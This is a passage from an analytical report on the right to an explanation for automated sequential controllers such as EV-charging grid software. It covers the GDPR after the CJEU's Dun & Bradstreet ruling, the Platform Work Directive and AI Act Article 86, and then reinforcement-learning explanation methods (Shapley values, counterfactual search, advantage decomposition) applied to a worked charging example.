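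The CJEU did not consider this problem, but its reasoning supports the whole-trajectory answer. Holding the history fixed at 19:00 also fixes the consequences of the fact the owner is asking about. The equivalent in CK's case would be to ask whether the phone company would have accepted her with a different address but the same credit score. It would still have refused, but that would not prove that her address was irrelevant to the refusal.

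The purpose of the right supports the same conclusion. The CJEU held that the explanation exists mainly so that people can express their view on a decision and contest it. An owner who learns that plugging in first determined the outcome for the whole evening can argue that the homes should take turns, but one who learns only that it made no difference at 19:00 will probably not object to the rule that made A the target.

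If a court adds the cuts together to reach the Article 22 threshold, consistency also requires the operator to explain the whole run, which a counterfactual about one cut does not do. The operator might object that rerunning an evening is speculative, because people might have behaved differently. This objection is weak in the charging example, since both cars charge all evening whatever the controller does. It is much stronger for an Uber driver, because a different fare in the morning could affect where the driver is in the afternoon and which passengers are nearby.

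The Court only said that the Austrian judges "could" find a counterfactual sufficient, so operators may explain the procedure in another way. For home A, a letter like this would probably be enough:

"Between 18:00 and 21:00 your local transformer was overloaded, and our software had to slow down one of two car chargers. At 18:00 it picked yours because you had plugged in first, and it kept slowing yours because we designed it to avoid switching between homes. By 21:00 your car had received 20.4 kWh less than it would have at full power, enough for about 120 kilometres of driving. If you had plugged in second, your charger would have run at full power all evening."

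The letter covers both the evening and the policy, and names the data the controller used to choose between the homes. The figure of 120 kilometres addresses the separate requirement to describe consequences, for which the 2018 guidelines recommend "real, tangible examples".

### Secrets and neighbours

A's owner also learns from the letter that B plugged in later. If the operator gave a more precise counterfactual, that A would have kept full power by plugging in after 17:42, A's owner would know to the minute when the neighbour had plugged in. If 40 homes shared the transformer, the same statement might not identify anyone. Credit agencies can often avoid this problem because they can vary one applicant's data while ignoring everyone else's. A controller that shares out limited capacity compares people with each other, so a complete explanation of one household's treatment may include facts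 about another's.

If an operator believes an explanation would contain other people's data or trade secrets, the CJEU requires it to give that information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. An Austrian law had excluded access, as a rule, when it would compromise a trade secret. The Court held that EU law does not allow this, because a member state cannot fix the outcome of the balancing in advance. Richard de la Tour expected few real conflicts over trade secrets, since in his view organisations do not have to disclose their algorithms. He also suggested that anonymised examples of similar cases could help people understand their own cases.

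The charging example supports him on trade secrets. Any switching penalty above zero would have produced the same result that evening, so A's owner needs to know that the penalty exists but not how large it is. The size would matter only if the scheme's objective included both switching and fairness, and someone wanted to argue that the engineers had balanced them badly.

Courts and authorities have nonetheless reached different results. *The Right to an Explanation in Practice* (Metikoš and Ausloos, 2025) examines cases from across the EU and finds disputes about the right's scope, its content and how to balance it against other interests. *Dun & Bradstreet en het recht op een uitleg* (Metikoš, 2025), a commentary on the ruling, describes Dutch cases in which Uber, Ola and Twitter failed to avoid explanations by invoking trade secrets or other people's privacy. But in September 2024 the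 bank bunq persuaded the District Court of The Hague that it did not have to give an explanation, because customers could use one to evade the bank's fraud detection, which would undermine its legal duties.

A network operator could try to use bunq's argument, since households that learn the rule might wait for a neighbour to plug in first. But the comparison is weak, because a household that waits only moves the cut to somebody else and the transformer remains protected, whereas a fraudster who evades detection defeats the purpose of the system.

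The Amsterdam Court of Appeal limited Article 15(1)(h) to decisions that meet the Article 22 test. The Austrian data protection authority had granted a request in 2020 even though the decision was not fully automated. Metikoš notes that it also set out a longer list of required information than the Amsterdam court did. The CJEU's answer in CK's case concerned only Article 22 decisions, so it did not settle this disagreement about scope. Under the Austrian approach, A's owner might receive an explanation even if an engineer had approved the cuts.

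### Whether anyone can check the explanation

CK realised something was wrong because her good score did not match the refusal. Most false explanations will be harder to spot. *A Procedural Sedative* (Metikoš, 2025) criticises the ruling mainly for letting organisations write and select their own explanations while excluding the technical information others would need to check them. Organisations have an interest in avoiding responsibility, so they may offer explanations that calm people but do little to help them contest the decision. Metikoš adds that different methods of interpreting the same opaque model can produce contradictory accounts. He concludes that the GDPR gives people a right to an explanation but not to an accurate one.

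A GDPR explanation must describe the procedure "actually applied", so an organisation that gives an inaccurate account has breached its duty. Advocate General Richard de la Tour also wanted people to receive enough information to verify that the method and criteria had really led to the result. The Court of Justice did not repeat that wording in its answer.

The ruling also does not exclude technical information as clearly as Metikoš suggests. The CJEU wrote that the "mere communication" of a formula is not enough, so a court could still require part of the formula in addition to a plain explanation if the person cannot contest the decision without that part. The Advocate General had proposed saying outright that organisations do not have to disclose their algorithms, but the Court left this out of its formal answer.

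The Advocate General defends withholding algorithms on the ground that information must be meaningful to the person who receives it, and a plain account is more useful to them than a formula only specialists understand. Metikoš replies that computer scientists could use technical information to criticise a system in more depth, even if the person affected cannot. Data protection authorities can do some of this scrutiny, since Article 58 of the GDPR entitles them to all the information they need from an organisation. But he points out that they are already overloaded and that companies could use the procedure for protecting secrets to delay explanations. He accepts that people can still learn the main parameters of their profile and how a change in their circumstances would have affected it.

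The criticism has more force for sequential controllers than for credit scores. The operator's letter to A attributes the cut to a preference against switching, but it would look just as convincing if the software had worked from a list that included A's address. A's owner has one advantage over CK because the situation repeats. The owner can let the neighbour plug in first one evening and see whether the controller still cuts A. If it does, the letter was wrong or incomplete. If it cuts B instead, the result is evidence against the list but does not prove that the switching penalty exists, because the controller might always cut whichever home plugged in first.

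Uber drivers cannot run such a controlled test, because demand and traffic change constantly. They could compare records with each other instead, if they have usable data. According to WageIndicator, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal held that Uber's PDF files did not count as a structured, machine-readable format for the drivers' personal data. With structured, machine-readable data, a union can analyse thousands of fares and compare the pattern with the company's account of its pricing.

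If the policy is a neural network, the operator may not be able to be sure that its explanation of a decision is accurate. For high-stakes decisions, Metikoš therefore prefers simpler models that people can interpret directly, and hopes that courts will read this requirement into Article 86 of the AI Act. The GDPR does not explicitly require such models. But an operator that cannot find out which procedure its software applied will struggle to describe it, and the CJEU has ruled that complexity is no excuse for failing to explain. Choosing an interpretable policy from the start may be the safest way to comply.

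### Separate duties for platform work

EU law now divides the duty to explain more clearly for people who work through digital platforms, such as Uber drivers. The Platform Work Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2831, protects them whether or not they are employees. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, it also covers software that only supports a human decision. The directive gave member states until 2 December 2026 to adopt national rules.

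Article 9 of the directive requires platforms to describe how their automated systems work in general. They must tell each driver the main parameters, their relative importance, and how the driver's data or behaviour influences decisions. They must provide this information by the driver's first working day, before the system has made any decisions about that driver, so it can only describe the system's policy.

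Article 11 of the directive lets drivers ask for an explanation of any individual decision that an automated system takes or supports, and the platform may answer orally or in writing. If the platform suspends or closes an account, refuses to pay for work or changes someone's contractual status, it must give written reasons no later than the day the decision takes effect. The directive's definition of automated decision-making systems lists the pricing of individual assignments among the decisions that can significantly affect workers. A driver may therefore be able to ask about one fare without first proving how all their fares together affected their income.

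The directive sets one duty to explain the policy and another to explain individual actions, but no separate duty to explain an episode. Suppose a driver's income falls by a fifth in March. The driver can find out the pricing system's main parameters and ask about any of the month's 400 fares, but neither answer has to explain why the total fell. To get that explanation, the driver would still have to use the GDPR and persuade a court to treat the month's successive prices as one decision.

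## Which AI Act duties reach grid, vehicle and trading controllers

In practice, the right to an explanation in Article 86 of the AI Act gives almost nothing to people affected by controllers in electricity grids, vehicles and financial markets, even though its wording suits sequential controllers better than the GDPR right does. Article 86 doesn't require personal data, and it also covers decisions in which an employee plays a real part. Most of the information the Act requires about these controllers goes to companies and authorities.

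The Act divides its duties between the provider, which develops a system or places it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it. Two lists identify high-risk systems. Annex I lists EU product laws. An AI system is high-risk if it is a product covered by one of these laws, or a safety component of one, but the law must also require an outside body to assess the product. Annex III lists uses, such as recruitment, credit scoring and the operation of critical infrastructure.

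The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the AI Act, took effect on 27 July 2026. It belongs to the same reform package as the GDPR changes, which are still only proposals. It narrowed the definition of a safety component and postponed the main duties for high-risk systems, but did not change the wording of Article 86 or Annex III.

### Who can ask, and for what

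Article 86 of the AI Act gives "any affected person subject to a decision" the right to an explanation, but does not settle whether a company can be such a person. The request goes to the deployer. For the two homes behind one transformer, the deployer would be the network operator, even if another firm had trained the controller and knew far more about it.

The deployer must have based the decision on output from a high-risk system listed in Annex III. The decision must meet the same threshold as under Article 22 of the GDPR, so home A's owner would again have to argue that 36 small cuts add up to one significant decision. The owner must also consider the effect harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. This condition depends on the owner's own view, so the deployer can't refuse to explain merely because it sees no harm.

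The phrase "on the basis of the output" in Article 86 fits an official who reads a score and then decides. A charging controller sends its command straight to the charger, with no separate decision by the operator. It still makes more sense to treat the operator as deciding through its software. If the operator were treated as having taken no decision, a deployer could avoid Article 86 by removing the last employee from the process.

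The deployer owes "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision-making procedure and of the "main elements of the decision taken". The role is easy to describe for home A, because the software chose between the homes and nobody reviewed the choice. The main elements are harder to identify. On a narrow reading, the operator could state only that A's charger ran at 4.2 kW from 18:00 to 21:00, which gives no reason for the decision. On a broader reading, the main elements include the overload, the order of plugging in and the preference against switching. Recital 171 supports the broader reading, since under it the explanation should give people a basis for exercising their rights.

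"Decision taken" refers to a past decision, so a person can learn about the policy only so far as it was a main element of that decision, as the switching penalty arguably was for A.

### How much this adds to the GDPR

BEUC, a federation of more than 40 European consumer organisations, argues in *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that an explanation under Article 86 must let people recognise when their rights have been violated. The explanation should therefore cover the system's purpose, the specific data and other inputs, and how these led to the outcome. BEUC expects the CJEU's reasoning about CK's phone contract to apply to Article 86 as well, because the wording is similar.

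BEUC also wants the Commission to issue guidelines telling deployers to explain significant decisions without waiting for a request. This would help with controllers in particular, because an owner whose car charges slowly may blame the cable or the battery and never suspect that software chose between two homes. If a deployer thinks it owes no explanation, BEUC wants it to give reasons for the refusal within a short, fixed time.

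The argument that Article 86 adds little rests on its third paragraph, which limits the right to situations where EU law does not already provide it. BEUC accepts in a footnote that Article 86 does not apply where the GDPR right to an explanation does. If the GDPR covers fully automated decisions made with personal data, Article 86 can extend the right only to decisions with meaningful human involvement and decisions made without personal data.

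The first of those additions is valuable for loans and job applications, because employees often make the final decision after seeing a score. It matters much less for sequential controllers, since hardly anyone reviews their choices one at a time. The second could matter more. A grid controller might see only the total load on a street and cut power to all of it, and an automated car might detect a pedestrian as a cluster of points. The GDPR would not apply to these systems if their data identified nobody, but Article 86 doesn't cover them either.

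### Electricity and traffic lights

Article 86 excludes systems listed in point 2 of Annex III. That point covers AI safety components used in managing and operating critical digital infrastructure and road traffic, and in supplying water, gas, heating and electricity.

Neither Article 86 nor recital 171 gives a reason for the exclusion. Articles 27 and 49 also treat these systems differently from most of Annex III. Article 27 exempts their deployers from assessing the impact on fundamental rights before use, and Article 49 has providers register them nationally instead of in the EU database. These differences suggest that legislators thought of the systems as protecting equipment and public safety rather than making decisions about individuals. Home A shows the weakness of that view, because a controller can protect a transformer by choosing which household to disadvantage.

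A's owner gets no explanation under Article 86, however the grid controller is classified. If the controller is a safety component, it is high-risk but falls under the exclusion. If it only optimises, it isn't high-risk under point 2, so Article 86 does not apply. Classification still determines whether the operator and its supplier have the Act's other duties, such as keeping logs.

Under the amended Article 3(14), a component can be a safety component because its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to people or property, or because its failure may endanger them. New paragraphs in Article 6 exclude systems used solely for non-safety aspects of things like performance optimisation, unless their failure would endanger health and safety. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) describes the new test as narrower. That is true of the intended-purpose condition, because the provider determines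 a system's intended purpose. The provider has less control over the failure condition, because labelling software an "optimiser" does not change the effects of its failure.

The European Commission published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) on 19 May 2026, before the amendment became law. The draft was open for comment until 23 July, and the Commission does not appear to have adopted a final version by early December. Even once adopted, the guidelines will not bind courts. The Commission acknowledges in the general part, *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026), that only the CJEU can interpret the Act authoritatively.

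*Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, summarises the draft's examples. A system that monitors traffic and adjusts the lights accordingly is high-risk, but one that analyses traffic flow without directly triggering changes is not. For electricity, software that detects anomalies in load distribution or grid stability is high-risk, but software that forecasts demand to optimise a grid is not, provided that other systems handle the core safety functions.

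If an operator uses a demand forecast to decide how many chargers can run at full power, and nothing else protects the transformer, a forecast that is too low could cause the transformer to overheat. The forecasting software would then probably be a safety component, despite its name.

In the examples, anomaly detection in a grid counts as high-risk although it may change nothing by itself, while a patrol robot in a heating plant does not count if it can only detect problems. Whether a system acts or only monitors therefore does not by itself determine whether it is high-risk. The difference may be how directly each system protects the infrastructure, but the final guidelines would need to make that clearer.

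According to McCann FitzGerald, the draft also requires the deployer to be a "critical entity", meaning an organisation that a member state has designated under the Critical Entities Resilience Directive. The same controller could therefore be high-risk at a large network operator but not at a small one. This condition does not appear in point 2 of Annex III, so a court could reject it.

The charging controller would probably be a safety component, because its purpose is to keep a transformer from overloading. Its switching penalty serves another purpose, but the exclusion covers only systems used *solely* for non-safety aspects. The operator's strongest counterargument is that a separate device would disconnect the transformer before it was damaged, so the controller only prevents a power cut. If the draft condition is kept, the controller would count as a safety component only if the operator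 were also a critical entity.

A controller must first count as an AI system, and Recital 12 of the Act excludes systems that run on rules written solely by people. If engineers wrote "cut whichever home plugged in first" by hand, the controller may not be an AI system, although a learned policy with identical behaviour would be one. The GDPR makes no such distinction, so it applies equally to both.

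### Vehicles and trading

Motor vehicles fall under Section B of Annex I, which lists product laws that have their own approval systems. Under the amended Article 2(2), only a few provisions of the AI Act apply directly to high-risk systems in these products. They deal with classification, real-world testing, changes to other EU laws, transitional rules and review. Article 86 is not among them, and it covers only Annex III systems anyway.

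Some of the Act's requirements will reach cars indirectly. The Act amends vehicle approval law so that the Commission must take the requirements for high-risk systems into account when it writes certain new vehicle rules. The European Parliament and Council expect laws in Section B to adopt requirements corresponding to Articles 8 to 15 in due course. Those include technical documentation, the ability to record events, and information for deployers, but not the right to an explanation or the duty to report serious incidents.

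The 2026 amendment moved factory machinery into Section B and requires the Commission to add rules to machinery law by August 2028. Those rules must also reflect the AI Act's duties to keep logs and report serious incidents. The Commission has no equivalent instruction for vehicle law, so whether a carmaker must report a crash depends on vehicle law's existing provisions.

Trading algorithms do not appear in Annex III. Its finance entries cover only assessing people's creditworthiness and pricing life and health insurance. If the retail broker whose software sells a customer's holdings also uses AI to score customers and set their borrowing limits, the scoring system is probably high-risk, and a customer could ask for an explanation of a low limit under Article 86. The software that later forces a sale only compares the value of the account with the loan. It probably falls outside Annex III,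 although the sale can cost the customer far more than a low limit would. Financial market law has separate rules for algorithms that place orders on exchanges.

Some sequential systems fall within Article 86. Point 4 of Annex III includes software that allocates tasks based on workers' behaviour or personal traits, which could describe Uber's assignment of rides. However, drivers will usually have a right to an explanation under the GDPR or the Platform Work Directive, and Article 86 does not apply where they do.

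### What remains, and who receives it

For a high-risk grid controller, the Act's other duties still apply. They produce information about actions, episodes and policies, but seldom for the household.

| Duty | What the information concerns | Who supplies it | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation (Annex IV) | Policy | Provider | Authorities, on request |
| Transparency and instructions (Article 13) | Actions, and the policy in general terms | Provider | Deployer |
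| Logs (Articles 12, 19 and 26) | Actions | Provider and deployer keep them | Authorities, on request |
| Notice of use (Article 26) | The fact that the system is in use | Deployer | Person affected |
| Serious incident report (Article 73) | Episode | Provider | Market surveillance authority |

Annex IV comes closest to requiring an explanation of the policy. The provider must document the system's general logic, the main design choices and the reasons for them, and "what the system is designed to optimise for". For the charging controller, that means writing down the switching penalty. A careful reader would also notice that the objective has no term for sharing the loss between households. If the engineers added the penalty to reduce wear on equipment, the documentation should record that reason too, which would help to distinguish it from a justification the operator thought of later.

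The provider must keep this documentation for ten years but may be its only reader. Providers of systems under point 2 of Annex III check their own compliance without an outside assessor, and authorities see the documents only if they ask. The 2026 amendment gives equality bodies and other authorities that protect fundamental rights a clearer way to get the documents through the market surveillance authority, which enforces the Act nationally, but households have no such access.

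Home A's owner can still complain to the market surveillance authority, because Article 85 allows anyone with grounds to suspect an infringement to do so and has no exception for critical infrastructure. BEUC argues that a right to complain is ineffective without the information needed to use it. The owner would have this problem, because the evidence of a badly designed objective is in a document that only the authority can demand.

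Article 13 requires systems to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret their output and use it appropriately. Where applicable, the provider's instructions must include information that helps deployers do this and describe any features that help explain the output. A control-room engineer could use these instructions and features to understand why the software cut A at 19:35. They could also help the operator answer A's request under the GDPR, since the operator cannot explain a policy that its supplier never described. But Article 13 itself does not entitle A's owner to the information.

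Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically, and defines the relevant events by their use in identifying risks and monitoring operation. It doesn't expressly require a record of every action or of the state that led to it. A log that contains each overload alarm but not which home the controller chose might arguably be enough for monitoring the transformer, but it would be useless for finding out why A kept losing.

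Providers and deployers must keep any logs they control for at least six months, unless other law sets a different period. If A's owner asks in June about a pattern that began in November, the logs from the first weeks may already have been deleted. The GDPR lets the owner request any surviving log entries about the household, but the AI Act gives no separate right to them.

Only one duty in the table serves the person affected, and it requires the least information. Under Article 26(11), deployers of Annex III systems that make or assist decisions about natural persons must tell those persons that they are subject to the system. The duty has no exception for critical infrastructure. If choosing between homes counts as a decision about the people who live in them, the operator would have to tell A's owner that a high-risk AI system was involved, but Article 86 would not require the operator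 to explain what the system did.

Article 73 covers serious incidents, including deaths, serious damage to property, and serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider must report an incident once it has established a causal link to the AI system or a reasonable likelihood of one. The general deadline is 15 days after the provider becomes aware of the incident, but it is 10 days for a death and two for serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider must then investigate. The investigation requires something close to an explanation of an episode, because examining a single command isn't enough to show that a controller helped cause a blackout.

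Energy companies will often report blackouts under laws other than the AI Act. Mondaq's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* explains that critical entities must report disruptions to essential services within 24 hours under the Critical Entities Resilience Directive. In their sectors, the draft guidance requires an additional AI Act report only for violations of fundamental rights. Its example is a system managing power supply that discriminates against low-income areas. Article 73(9) is worded slightly differently and narrows the reporting duty only for *providers* with equivalent duties under other EU law. A software firm that sells a controller to a network operator may not be a critical entity, so it might still have to report a blackout under the AI Act.

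The discrimination example also looks little like a usual incident such as a blackout, which has a start and an end. A bias in the distribution of power cuts may appear only over many evenings. To report it, the provider would have to choose a period, compare areas and probably describe the policy that produced the difference. Besides showing repeated cuts, the owner of home A would need evidence that the pattern violated a fundamental right, for example because the software disadvantaged people of a particular ethnic origin.

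### When the duties begin

The main duties for Annex III systems have been delayed until 2 December 2027, and those for Annex I systems until 2 August 2028, mainly because technical standards were late and national authorities were slow to prepare. The delay covers Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which contain the rules on classification, documentation, logs and deployers' duties. The Commission had proposed linking the start to the availability of standards, but Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) reports that the Council and Parliament insisted on fixed dates. By October 2026, only one of the planned standards for high-risk systems, the one on quality management, had been published, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025).

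The amendment did not postpone Chapter IX, which contains Article 86, so the article has applied since 2 August 2026 under the Act's general timetable. A person refused a loan in December 2026 could therefore argue that the lender already owes them an explanation. Annex III lists credit scoring today, and a lender does not need the delayed technical standards to explain a decision.

Two provisions count against this reading. Article 86 applies only to high-risk systems, and Article 6(2), the rule that makes Annex III systems high-risk, does not apply until December 2027. Article 111(2) is a stronger objection. It exempts operators, including deployers, of high-risk systems that were on the market or in service before that date, unless the design changes significantly from then on. The exemption covers the whole Act apart from its prohibited practices. Any high-risk system in use before December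 2027 must have entered service before then, so the exemption would cover it unless its design later changes significantly. McCann FitzGerald also reads the rule as exempting high-risk systems in use before the date.

On this reading, Article 86 cannot bind any deployer before 2 December 2027, even though it is formally in force. No court appears to have ruled on the point. In the pending case about automated telecoms bills, a Bulgarian court has asked the CJEU about Article 86, but the bills date from before the article applied, so the CJEU may not answer.

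The exemption can last well beyond 2027. If an operator installs a grid controller in 2026 and doesn't change its design, the operator may never have to keep logs under the Act, and the supplier may never have to write the Annex IV documentation. New units of the same type and model can also be exempt, as long as the design stays the same. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, and this deadline would apply to a city's high-risk traffic-light controller.

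The exemption is harder to apply to controllers that keep learning. Recital 177 equates a significant design change with a "substantial modification", which the Act defines partly by what the provider foresaw in its initial conformity assessment. A controller installed in 2026 will not have had that assessment. If it learns a new way of choosing between homes in 2029, the operator can argue that the design is unchanged because the learning algorithm is the same. A's owner could reasonably disagree, because the policy that decides who loses power is new.

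## Methods for explaining learned controllers, and how well they work

If engineers wrote the charging policy by hand, the operator can look up why the software cut home A. If the controller learned its policy, someone has to infer the reasons from its behavior and may get them wrong. Researchers test whether such an explanation is faithful, meaning that it matches what the policy computes, and whether people who receive it predict or judge the controller better than people who don't. An explanation may pass only one of these tests because it is clear but false, or accurate but unreadable.

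Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026), in *BXRL*, pooled three surveys of the field and counted 105 papers on explaining actions, 192 on policies and only 11 on trajectories. Home A's owner is asking about an evening, which is a trajectory, so few of these papers address that kind of question.

### Dividing an action among its inputs

One way to explain an action is to calculate how much each input contributed to it. The usual tool is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 for dividing a payoff among players who cooperate. To apply it to a controller, start with every input hidden and reveal them one at a time. After each step, note how much the probability of the action has changed, and credit that change to the input just revealed. The result depends on the order, so repeat the process for every possible order and take the average. Input i then receives

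φᵢ = average over all orders of [f(C ∪ {i}) − f(C)],

where C is the set of inputs revealed before i, and f(C) is the probability of the action given only the inputs in C. The credits add up to the difference between the probability with everything revealed and the probability with everything hidden.

f(C) is hard to define because a policy gives an output only for a complete state. Beechey and colleagues' version of the method, SVERL, averages the policy's choices over all the states that the controller visits and that match the revealed inputs. The alternative is to fill in the hidden inputs with values from randomly chosen moments, which can produce combinations that could never occur.

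Home A shows how much depends on this choice. Take the cut at 19:00 and two inputs: which home plugged in first, and which home is already on reduced power. Suppose A plugs in first on half of all evenings and the overload always lasts three hours.

| | Matching states only | Values mixed at random |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of cutting A, nothing revealed | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Revealed: A plugged in first | 1.00 | 0.51 |
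| Revealed: A is already on reduced power | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Revealed: both | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Credit to plugging in first | 0.25 | 0.007 |
| Credit to being on reduced power | 0.25 | 0.493 |

Both columns are correct calculations. The one using matching states measures how well each fact predicts the action. Anyone who knows that A plugged in first can predict the cut, so that fact gets half the credit. The one mixing values at random measures how much the policy's action at 19:00 depends on each fact, and it depends almost entirely on which home is already on reduced power. (The small remainder comes from 18:00, when neither home is on reduced power and the policy does use the plug-in order.) An operator could tell A's owner, with equal mathematical support, that plugging in first accounted for half of the decision or for about 1% of it.

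Beechey and colleagues prefer matching states because random mixing tests the policy on impossible situations, such as A having plugged in first while B is on reduced power. But matching states can give credit to an input the policy never uses if it is correlated with one the policy does use. If households in one district tend to come home early and plug in first, the address would get credit even though the software ignores addresses. Random mixing would give the address zero, which is accurate about the program but hides the fact that the rule mostly affects one district. Someone investigating discrimination would want both figures, and an operator that reports one should say how it was calculated.

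SVERL can explain a controller's behaviour, the outcomes of that behaviour, or someone's predictions of those outcomes. Beechey and colleagues illustrate the difference with a car that follows road signs showing a direction and a distance. At the first junction, the sign points right and gives a distance of ten miles. The direction and the distance each add 0.25 to the probability of turning right, but neither contributes to the outcome, because both turnings lead to the destination by equally long routes. At the next junction, a wrong turn takes the car off the map, and each input accounts for 2.5 points of the expected return of 9.

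Prediction scores and outcome scores differ in a game of noughts and crosses between two perfect players. Every position leads to a draw, so no square helps an observer predict the result, and all prediction scores are zero. But if the opponent is about to complete a line, the squares that show the threat get high outcome scores, because a player who could not see them might fail to block it.

"Outcome" here means the controller's own return. For the charging controller, that includes switching penalties but not the energy missing from A's car, so an outcome explanation calculated in the standard way would leave out the only outcome A's owner cares about. Beechey and colleagues write that the framework can be extended to other outcomes but leave that to future work. The calculation also hides inputs only in the state being examined and assumes full information in every other state, so it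 still explains only one moment.

The amount of computation grows quickly with the number of inputs, because the calculation covers every subset of them. The largest example in the SVERL paper is a version of Minesweeper on a four-by-four grid, with about 175,000 states and 16 inputs, which have 65,536 subsets. A controller with one input for each of 40 homes would have more than a trillion subsets, so an operator would have to estimate the values from samples. Beechey and colleagues outline how to do this but don't test how accurate the estimates are.

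They also warn that Shapley values do not reveal causal mechanisms and that readers easily read too much into them. In their own 2023 paper, they accidentally swapped the contributions of two inputs in a taxi example and misrepresented them in the discussion. An operator's customer service staff can misread the method's output too, since even its inventors did.

### Finding the smallest change that alters an action

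Another approach searches for situations in which the controller would have acted differently. *STACHE* (Elashkin and Grumberg, 2025) describes each state by a few factors, such as a taxi's position and its passenger's location. The distance between two states is the sum of the differences in their numerical factors, plus one for each non-numerical factor that differs. The algorithm starts from the state that needs explaining and checks what the controller would do in each state one unit away. It continues outwards from states where the action stays the same, and it records states where the action changes without searching beyond them.

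The robustness region is the connected set of states in which the controller's action stays the same, and it indicates how stable that action is. The minimal counterfactual is the nearest state with a different action, which gives the smallest change that would have changed the action.

Elashkin and Grumberg tried this on a game in which a taxi collects and delivers a passenger. When the taxi was next to the passenger, a fully trained policy picked the passenger up, and the robustness region contained only three states. They differed only in the destination, which is irrelevant to a pickup. Moving the taxi or the passenger by one step changed the action, as it should. When the taxi still had to drive to the passenger, the region for "go south" contained 125 states, because south was the right direction for many combinations of passenger and destination. A half-trained policy went the wrong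 way from the same spot, and its region contained one state.

A large region is therefore not always better than a small one, and its size is informative only if one knows how precise the action should be. In a second game, where an agent crosses an empty room, "move forward" had a region of 16 states at one point and only two at another. Almost any disturbance at the second point would have changed the agent's course, a weakness that was not visible in its overall score.

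The method is faithful in a strict sense, because every answer comes from the policy itself. It requires only the ability to give the policy situations and see its responses, so a regulator could run the search without the supplier revealing its source code or weights. But someone has to choose the factors and their units. If the charging controller's state includes the transformer load in kilowatts, a change of one kilowatt counts the same as swapping the homes, and measuring the load in watts would give a different "smallest" change.

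For the cut at 19:35, the order of plugging in would fall inside the robustness region, and the minimal counterfactual would be that B was already on reduced power. Like any one-step answer, this explanation is exact but omits the history. Elashkin and Grumberg list extending the method to whole trajectories as future work.

### Ranking trajectories and trying alternatives

Methods for episodes usually begin by looking for the moments that mattered. An older measure scores a state by the gap between the best and the worst action available in it:

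I(s) = max q(s, a) − min q(s, a).

If the gap is large, a wrong choice has serious consequences. In *Know your Trajectory*, Clifford F, Jay and colleagues (2025) multiply this gap by a measure of how close the controller is to its goal, then average the products over a trajectory to score it. They rank many recorded trajectories and select one with a good outcome from the top of the list. At each state along it, they forbid the action that the controller took, force another, and let the controller continue. Comparing the original with these counterfactual trajectories is meant to explain why the controller took this path and not another.

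They tested the ranking on recordings from throughout training, which mixed good and bad runs. In a simulated moon landing, the five highest-scoring trajectories earned an average reward of 207 and took 319 steps. When they ranked by the gap alone, the top five earned 117 and ran to the limit of 1,000 steps. The difference was small in a simpler task, swinging up a jointed pendulum, at 68.8 steps against 70.0. Every alternative to the highest-scoring pendulum trajectory took longer than the original, while the gap-only ranking picked a trajectory with shorter alternatives.

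These tests show that the score can find good runs, but not that seeing those runs helps anyone understand the controller better. Clifford F and colleagues also found the ranking less informative for a fully trained controller, whose trajectories are nearly all of similar quality, and most controllers in commercial use will be fully trained. A grid controller also has no final goal to be close to. A method that selects the controller's best run and shows that every departure from it would have been worse is badly suited to complaints, because the person complaining has already chosen the episode, usually because it went badly.

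Another problem with the gap measure is that it scores importance to the controller's objective, which can be the reverse of importance to the person affected. In the charging example, the gap after 18:00 is always c, the penalty for a switch. At 18:00 neither home is on reduced power yet, so the controller can pick either without a penalty, and the gap is zero. (The order of plugging in only breaks the tie.) The score would therefore rank 18:00 as the least important moment of the evening, although the choice made then determined A's outcome.

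Forcing alternatives works much better if the operator applies it to A's own evening and measures the energy A loses. If the operator forces a cut to B at 18:00, the controller keeps cutting B and A loses nothing. If the operator forces the change at 19:30, A loses 10.2 kWh, and at 20:55 A still loses 19.8 kWh. The comparison shows that the choice at 18:00 was decisive, and A's owner can follow it without mathematics.

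### How much of an outcome belongs to each action

Forcing a different choice shows how much that choice could have changed the outcome, but the effects of separate choices overlap and do not add up to the outcome. A different choice at 18:00 could have saved A 20.4 kWh, and a different choice at 19:30 could have saved 10.2 kWh. The total, 30.6 kWh, is more than A lost. Dividing the outcome among the choices without double counting requires comparing the controller with a reference policy, which is another way of choosing, used as a baseline.

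Reinforcement learning already has a suitable quantity, the advantage, which Rachum and colleagues describe as how much better an action was than expected. Let v(s) be the outcome expected from state s if the reference policy makes every choice from then on. Let q(s, a) be the outcome expected if the controller takes action a first and the reference policy takes over afterwards. The advantage of the action is the difference:

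A(s, a) = q(s, a) − v(s).

If chance plays no part and later amounts count in full, q(sₜ, aₜ) equals rₜ₊₁ + v(sₜ₊₁), the amount from this step plus what the reference policy would produce afterwards. Each advantage is then rₜ₊₁ + v(sₜ₊₁) − v(sₜ). When all the advantages in an episode are added together, every v except the first cancels, because each appears once with a plus and once with a minus and nothing remains to be expected at the end. This leaves

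outcome − v(s₀) = sum of the advantages.

For home A, the outcome is the energy withheld from its car, so a positive "advantage" is an extra loss. The reference is strict alternation, with A cut at 18:00, B at 18:05, A at 18:10 and so on, which would have cut A 18 times and withheld 10.2 kWh. The controller did what alternation would have done at 18:00, 18:10 and every second step after that, so those actions have an advantage of zero. At the other 18 steps it cut A instead of B, and each of those actions has an advantage of about 0.57 kWh. Together they add up to 10.2 kWh, the difference between the 20.4 kWh that A lost and what it would have lost under alternation.

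Other references give different answers for the same evening.

| Reference policy | A's loss under it | Extra loss to explain | Actions that account for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict alternation, A first | 10.2 kWh | 10.2 kWh | Every second cut from 18:05, 0.57 kWh each |
| A until 19:30, then B | 10.2 kWh | 10.2 kWh | The 18 cuts from 19:30, 0.57 kWh each |
| Always B | 0 kWh | 20.4 kWh | All 36 cuts, 0.57 kWh each |
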